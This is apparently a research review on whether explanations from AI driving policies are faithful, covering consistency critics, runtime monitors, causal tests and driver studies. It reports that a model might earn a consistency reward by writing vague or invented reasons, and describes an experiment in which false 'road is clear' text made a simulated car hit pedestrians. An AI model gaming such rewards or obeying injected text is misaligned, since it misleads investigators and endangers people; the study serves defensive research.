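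A more basic limitation of a consistency reward is that the model can earn it by changing either the trajectory to fit the text or the text to fit the trajectory. If it learns to change the text, the text will accurately describe what the car is about to do, but the stated reason may still be invented. That might be good enough to tell a passenger whether the car will stop, but it would not help an investigator work out why the car failed to stop.

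### Locating the disagreement

A learned critic called Pinocchio, from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), breaks consistency down into separate links. The researchers used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to label examples. For each one, Gemini judged whether:

- the justification fits the images
- the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification
- the planned positions carry out the manoeuvre
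- the planned positions fit the justification.

It also checked the description of the scene against the front camera image. Suppose a model writes that a pedestrian is crossing and then chooses to keep its speed. If the images show the pedestrian and the trajectory keeps the speed, the fault lies in the step from justification to manoeuvre. Knowing which step failed is more useful to an engineer than a single consistency score.

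However, the labels depend on Gemini's judgement, and its instructions allow some vague justifications to count as consistent. "Proceeding with caution" fits almost any trajectory. If engineers used such a critic as a reward, the model could learn to avoid contradictions by writing vague justifications. The critic also checks only whether the justification and trajectory are consistent, not whether one influenced the other. Researchers would still have to change the justification and see whether the trajectory changes.

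### Checking consistency during the drive

Carmakers could also check consistency while the car is driving and switch to a fallback when the text and trajectory disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* presents a monitor for this and tests it on Alpamayo 1.5. The main difficulty is that the text describes movement relative to the scene, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. To check whether the car will "pass the parked van on the left", the monitor needs the van's position. Matching the word "left" to a leftward path would not be enough, especially on a bend. The monitor is therefore designed to relate the text to the trajectory and the scene instead of matching keywords to a few fixed actions.

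Even an accurate monitor could raise too many false alarms. Suppose one plan in 200 contradicts its written reasoning, and the monitor catches 90% of these contradictions but also flags 5% of consistent plans. Out of 10,000 plans, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 498. A car that braked at every alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and could surprise the driver behind.

The monitor also cannot determine from a contradiction alone whether the text or the trajectory is wrong. If the text describes a stop but the car continues, the car may be about to run a red light, or the language model may have hallucinated one. A consistency check misses errors that the text and trajectory share. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it can write that the road is clear and drive on, and the check will find no contradiction.

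Mayumu and colleagues therefore propose adding checks independent of the driving model. A smaller vision-language model would compare the text with the scene and the trajectory. If its confidence were low, the RSS formulas would set a minimum level of safety. They have not reported testing this system. Its main advantage is that a distance rule can stop the car for a pedestrian missing from the driving model's written reasoning, if the car's sensors detect that person.

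### When text steers the car

If engineers make the trajectory depend on the text, errors in the text can cause driving errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing obstacles on the simulated road and telling Alpamayo 1.5 throughout the drive that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model had stopped for the obstacle every time when it used its own text.

| Obstacle | Result with the false text |
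|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Hit in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | Hit in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | The model still stopped in every run |

The text could override what the cameras showed when the obstacle was small, but not when it filled the lane. Four runs per obstacle are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and false text might influence a model less when it drives on familiar images. But the result is troubling because pedestrians are harder to see than cars and easier to injure.

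The model's own text can also cause failures. On a simulated suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route all four times. The text was a faithful explanation in an important sense, because it helped cause the car to stop and an engineer could have read it to see what was wrong.

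Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. In their view, ORION's loose connection between text and trajectory makes it robust to errors in its reasoning but makes its explanations unreliable. Their results suggest that ORION is not very robust, because a warning about a pedestrian made it drive faster and a repeated word made it slow down. A design like OmniDrive's, in which the planner never receives the text, would prevent errors in the text from affecting the trajectory. But the text would then explain the trajectory only if both happened to respond to the same things.

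A compromise would be to limit what the text can change. For instance, it could make the car slow down or choose between two safe paths, but not cancel braking for an obstacle that a separate system had detected. This might have saved the simulated pedestrians, but the car would still have stopped for an imaginary speed bump on the suburban route.

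## What evidence would show that a policy is interpretable?

Researchers often call a driving policy interpretable because it comes with a heat map, a decision tree or a written reason. But a policy can come with all three and still leave people with a false idea of why the car braked. The word becomes testable when researchers divide it into claims that an experiment could refute:

- The explanation is faithful. If the text gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing down, removing the cyclist should change the plan.
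- It covers the cases that matter, such as emergency braking and near-collisions, as well as ordinary driving.
- It is stable. A change with no bearing on the decision, such as a different cloud in the sky, should not alter it.
- A person can use it to predict what the car will do, correct its behaviour or investigate a crash.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, the explanation "The car is driving carefully" is stable, but nobody could use it to find out why the car stopped.

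### Judging faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell by reading whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against grading explanations by comparing them with reasons that people wrote, because those reasons describe how the model should have decided. A faithful explanation of a policy that brakes for a bad reason has to give that reason.

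*UniDrive* (2026) tests its "core claims of interpretability and trustworthiness" by showing 25 licensed drivers explanations from its model and another model, Video-LLaMA, side by side, and asking which were more useful, accurate and trustworthy. The drivers could compare each description with the scene, but they could not tell whether the model had used what it described.

An explanation that helps people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation suspicious and reject more of the wrong answers, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

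*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* sets a very strict standard. If researchers overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's text, the car must plan a right turn, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original plan through another route. A policy can only meet this standard if its text and trajectory agree, but their agreement does not prove that it does.

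Few passengers would want a car that fully met this standard, because a false sentence could then make it ignore a pedestrian in plain view. It makes more sense to measure how faithful explanations are in different situations, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They expect every method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes. A carmaker might show that its explanations are reliable for stops at red lights but not for small sideways movements. Passengers who knew about this exception could still use the explanations.

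An overall average can hide the exceptions that matter most. Suppose 950 of 1,000 explanations (95%) are faithful, but the sample includes only 20 cases of emergency braking, and eight of those explanations (40%) are faithful. A crash investigator would care much more about the emergency braking rate than the overall rate. Researchers therefore need a separate, larger sample of emergencies. Even if 95 of 100 emergency explanations were faithful, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

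### Controls for a causal test

The edit in a causal test can have side effects. Each of these controls rules out a different mistake:

| Control | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| Put the original text back unchanged, with the same random seed | Crediting the text with an effect of the replacement procedure or of random noise |
| Insert a paraphrase | Mistaking a reaction to new wording for a reaction to new meaning |
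| Edit random internal features by the same amount | Crediting a chosen feature with an effect that any edit of that size would have |
| Measure a reference effect, such as blanking the cameras | Treating a tiny effect as important because it is statistically significant |
| Use data of the kind the model was trained on | Measuring how the model copes with unfamiliar images instead of how it normally drives |

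The test needs a paraphrase that keeps the decision and an altered text that changes it. Manalu and colleagues had one language model write both kinds of text and used another, from a different family, to check that the decision had changed as intended. It is also useful to test scrambled words, since ORION responded to them much as it did to the intact text.

The random-feature control also provides a simple significance test. Suppose researchers edit a chosen set of three features, then 99 random sets of three by the same amount, and four of the random sets have at least as large an effect:

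p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05

Researchers must choose the features on one set of scenes and run the test on another. Motzkus and Bernhard did not report such a split when they removed three features from GTRS.

A reference effect also helps to interpret a negative result. If a new text leaves the trajectory unchanged, the text may have no influence, or the software may have failed to insert it. Blanking the cameras shows only that the trajectory can change. To check the insertion, researchers need an edit that should change the trajectory whatever the text means, such as deleting a part of the stored text that the planner is known to use.

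Edited images also need to be checked. Manalu and colleagues compared three programs for removing objects by having five people rate the results for realism, completeness and damage to the rest of the picture. The best program, which could also remove shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61 out of 5, while the others averaged 3.40 and 3.65. Removing these traces matters because a policy might still brake for the red glow of a tail light after the car is gone. The researchers excluded scenes in which such traces remained.

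Researchers can test a heat map by covering parts of the camera image. If the highlighted areas determine the plan, covering them should change it, and covering everything else should not. Researchers should also cover random areas of the same size, because an image with covered areas is unlike those the network was trained on, and this alone might change the plan.

Large tests usually use software to classify what each text describes, and classification errors can distort the result. Nguyen and colleagues compared the majority vote of three language models with human judgements on 200 samples. Agreement was nearly perfect, with kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.94 for all four properties.

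### Stability and planted faults

To test stability, researchers make a small change to the input that barely alters the planned trajectory and check whether the explanation stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the common tests of faithfulness but note that it is better at disproving faithfulness than proving it. The test also assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs have similar reasons. A policy could stop at a junction because of a red light in one image and because of the car ahead in the next, in which case a different explanation would be correct.

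An explanation that never changes would pass a stability test, so researchers also need a test in which the reason for the car's action changes. If they replace a red light with a green one and the car still stops for the vehicle in front, the explanation should no longer include the red light.

In most tests, nobody knows the policy's true reasons. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault:

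1. They train one copy of a policy on recordings in which a harmless yellow roadside sign nearly always accompanies braking, and another copy on recordings without this pattern.
2. They add and remove the sign in new images to confirm that only the first copy brakes for it.
3. They produce explanations for both copies in scenes where both brake, some with the sign and some without.
4. They give the explanations to engineers who do not know which copy is which and ask them to find the fault.

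A good explanation should identify the sign as a cause of the first copy's behaviour but not the second's. An engineer who examined ten such pairs, each with a different planted fault, would have only about a 1% chance of picking the faulty copy at least nine times by guessing. The engineer should also have to name the fault, since they might otherwise pick a copy just because its heat maps look untidy. Even if the engineer succeeds, the method might still miss natural faults, which may be spread over many features and harder to describe than a yellow sign.

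### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) groups tests of interpretability by how closely they resemble the real use of an explanation. An application-grounded test has real users do their real task. For a driving policy, crash investigators might try to find the cause of a recorded failure with and without the explanation. A human-grounded test gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as watching a clip and predicting what the car will do. A functionally grounded test involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of branches in a decision tree.

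Substitute measures, such as the size of a tree, are easy to compute, but they are informative only if earlier experiments have shown that they matter to people. A tree with four leaves is probably easier to use than one with 1,800 tests, but whether a tree with eight leaves is easier than one with 12 depends on what the leaves contain and who is reading them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest a harder task than prediction, in which people say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. A passenger might have to judge whether the car would still have yielded if the pedestrian had stood a metre further from the kerb. Researchers could then edit the scene and run the policy to find the answer. The equivalent task for engineers is to repair the policy by using the explanation to choose new training data, then retraining it and checking whether the late braking disappears.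 Comparing their results with those of a team given the same time but no explanation would show how much the explanation had helped.

### Experiments with drivers and passengers

Some people want explanations, and a lack of them was the most common complaint in the Porsche experiment. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), an early experiment, tested what these explanations should contain. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked automatically for obstacles. They heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", a combination of the two, or nothing.

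Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Messages that included a reason made people more accepting of the system. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, such as anxiety and annoyance. Koo and colleagues suggest the combined message gave them too much to process.

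The evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers examined six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found an effect on only one. Its F statistic of 6.92 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which is not significant after a standard correction for six tests (0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008). For the effect on feelings, the paper reports p < 0.001, but its F statistic of 5.90 corresponds to about 0.018. The messages were also fixed phrases that matched the programmed braking, so the experiment tested communication and could not show whether an explanation was faithful to a learned policy.

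Tambwekar and Gombolay measured understanding directly in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023). In an online study, 231 people watched a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next actions in four clips. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a basic text, a simplified text or program code.

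People who received the tree later predicted an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more clips correctly, out of four, than those who received either text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so choosing a format by opinion alone would have favoured the text. Trust did not differ significantly between formats. The best format also depended on the reader, since the simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. No group repeated the task without a description, so the study can compare the formats but cannot show how much of each group's improvement came from practice.

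### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested wrong explanations on 232 people. Participants watched videos of simulated driving in nine situations, each shown with three explanations. In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian. One explanation was accurate, another gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third got both the action and the reason wrong, stating that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The driving was identical in all three videos.

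| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences were statistically significant. Confidence in the driving fell by 2.3 points even though the driving had not changed, so people seem to treat a wrong explanation as a sign of a bad driver. When an explanation misdescribed the action, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if following the explanation would have led to an accident.

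People noticed these errors, but the errors were easy to see. Anyone watching the video could tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, and seeing three explanations of the same event made the contrast more obvious. An unfaithful explanation can still match the scene. If the text gives brake lights as the reason for a decision they played no part in, a passenger who sees them will probably count the explanation as accurate. Every video in the experiment also had an explanation, so the experiment does not show that accurate explanations made people more comfortable.

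*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use an explanation to catch a mistake. Participants directed a simulated car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and justified it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and their explanations contained a planted clue, such as any mention of the weather. Participants had learned to recognise these clues beforehand.

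In a study with 30 people, participants accepted significantly less bad advice when it was explained with sentences than with highlighted images. Decision trees took longer to read, but people using them made fewer mistakes in a row. A second study, with 60 people, adapted the type of explanation to each person. People gave more positive feedback during the task when they got the types they liked. But they also accepted more bad advice and took longer routes than with a method that switched to the most helpful type when a mistake seemed likely.

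Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and designed the clues to be reliable. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) similarly describes explanations generated from the simulator's record of the scene. Such experiments can show how people would use a faithful explanation, but a real driving network may not provide one.

### Why more trust is not evidence

Trust is a popular measure because researchers can collect it with a questionnaire. Some studies do not even need a working explanation. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) showed people 38 driving clips without explanations, then asked which seat they would choose in an ordinary car, an automated car and an automated car with explanations. Their answers could show whether they liked the idea of explanations, but not whether explanations would help them understand a car.

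Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to an explanation's content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Explanations that raise trust without being true could be dangerous in a supervised car. Suppose a policy plans something unsafe in ten out of 1,000 difficult scenes. Without explanations, drivers intervene in eight of the ten. With fluent but false explanations, they feel calmer and intervene in only five. Average trust rises, but the number of unsafe plans that nobody stops also rises, from two to five.

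A useful explanation should lower people's trust when the car is about to make a mistake. Researchers should therefore record interventions separately for good and bad plans, in a simulator so that a missed intervention hurts nobody. If the explanation makes people intervene less on both kinds of plan, it has made them more compliant without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users stop and ask why the AI might be wrong. An engineer or investigator has time for this, but someone supervising a car at 90 km/h does not.

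### Can passengers predict whether the car will yield?

A prediction test avoids asking people how much they trust or like an explanation. Suppose passengers have to predict whether a car will yield to a pedestrian. Without explanations, 60% of their predictions are correct, and with explanations, 70% are. If each person makes one prediction, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level is:

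n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The experiment therefore needs about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. The number is large because a single right-or-wrong answer gives little information about a person's understanding.

Asking each person for more predictions helps, although related answers, like repeated drives, count for less than independent ones. With 20 predictions each and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number of predictions rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9:

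353 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 51 people per group

A finer measure can also reduce the number of participants a study needs. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) asked people to predict when a car would change lanes and measured their error in seconds. But it had only ten participants. With five people in each of two groups, a difference must be about two standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

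When participants predict what the car will do, the explanation must not give away the answer. A passenger who reads that the car will yield can predict this correctly without understanding the policy. The correct prediction would show only that the explanation is accurate, which is still useful. Participants should therefore study one set of scenes with explanations, then make predictions in new scenes without explanations.

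The test should also include equal numbers of scenes in which the car yields and scenes in which it does not. If the car yields in 90 out of 100 scenes, someone who always predicts that it will yield is right 90% of the time but misses every failure to yield. Evaluators should report separate results for the scenes in which the car should have yielded but did not. *When2Talk* (2026) notes that risk, timing and driving difficulty all affect how people respond to explanations, so the scenes should vary in these respects as well.

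A third group could read explanations by a driving instructor who has seen only the videos. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human explanations as a baseline for tests with real users. If the instructor's guesses helped just as much, passengers might be learning about traffic in general rather than about this policy. Detecting smaller differences would take far more people. Distinguishing 70% from 65% would take about 1,370 people per group if each made one prediction.

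Even a clear improvement would establish only that the explanation is useful. The causal tests would still have to show that it is faithful.

### What investigators and regulators need

A crash investigator has to be able to reproduce the car's decision. The car should therefore keep a synchronised record of:

- the camera images and other sensor data
- the software version and the random seed
- the passenger's style setting or stored profile, and any spoken request
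- the written reasoning, as it was at the time
- every trajectory the policy considered, its score and the one it selected
- any change made by a safety check or the controller, and the final steering and brake commands
- the driver's own use of the pedals and wheel.

The investigator first reruns the policy on the recorded inputs and checks that it produces the recorded trajectory, within a stated tolerance of perhaps a few centimetres. If the trajectories do not match, explanations of the rerun may not apply to the crash. If they match, the investigator can remove the pedestrian or change the style setting, with the usual controls, and see what would have happened.

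If a policy generates trajectories from random noise, investigators should also rerun it with other seeds. If 90 out of 100 seeds produce the dangerous plan, the policy reliably fails in that situation. If only three do, the crash depended partly on chance, and investigators should find out why no later check rejected the plan. The written reasoning has to come from the original record, because Alpamayo-R1's text often changed with the seed.

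Regulators care more about how the policy behaves across many situations. They could keep a secret set of scenes, including some with planted faults, and require the carmaker to state in advance how often its explanations will identify the cause. If an explanation method made no errors in 300 independent scenes, the regulator could be about 95% confident that its error rate in similar scenes was below 1%. The test would have to use the model version that runs in the car, with its safety checks and controller. The carmaker would have to repeat the test after any update that could change the reasons for the policy's decisions.
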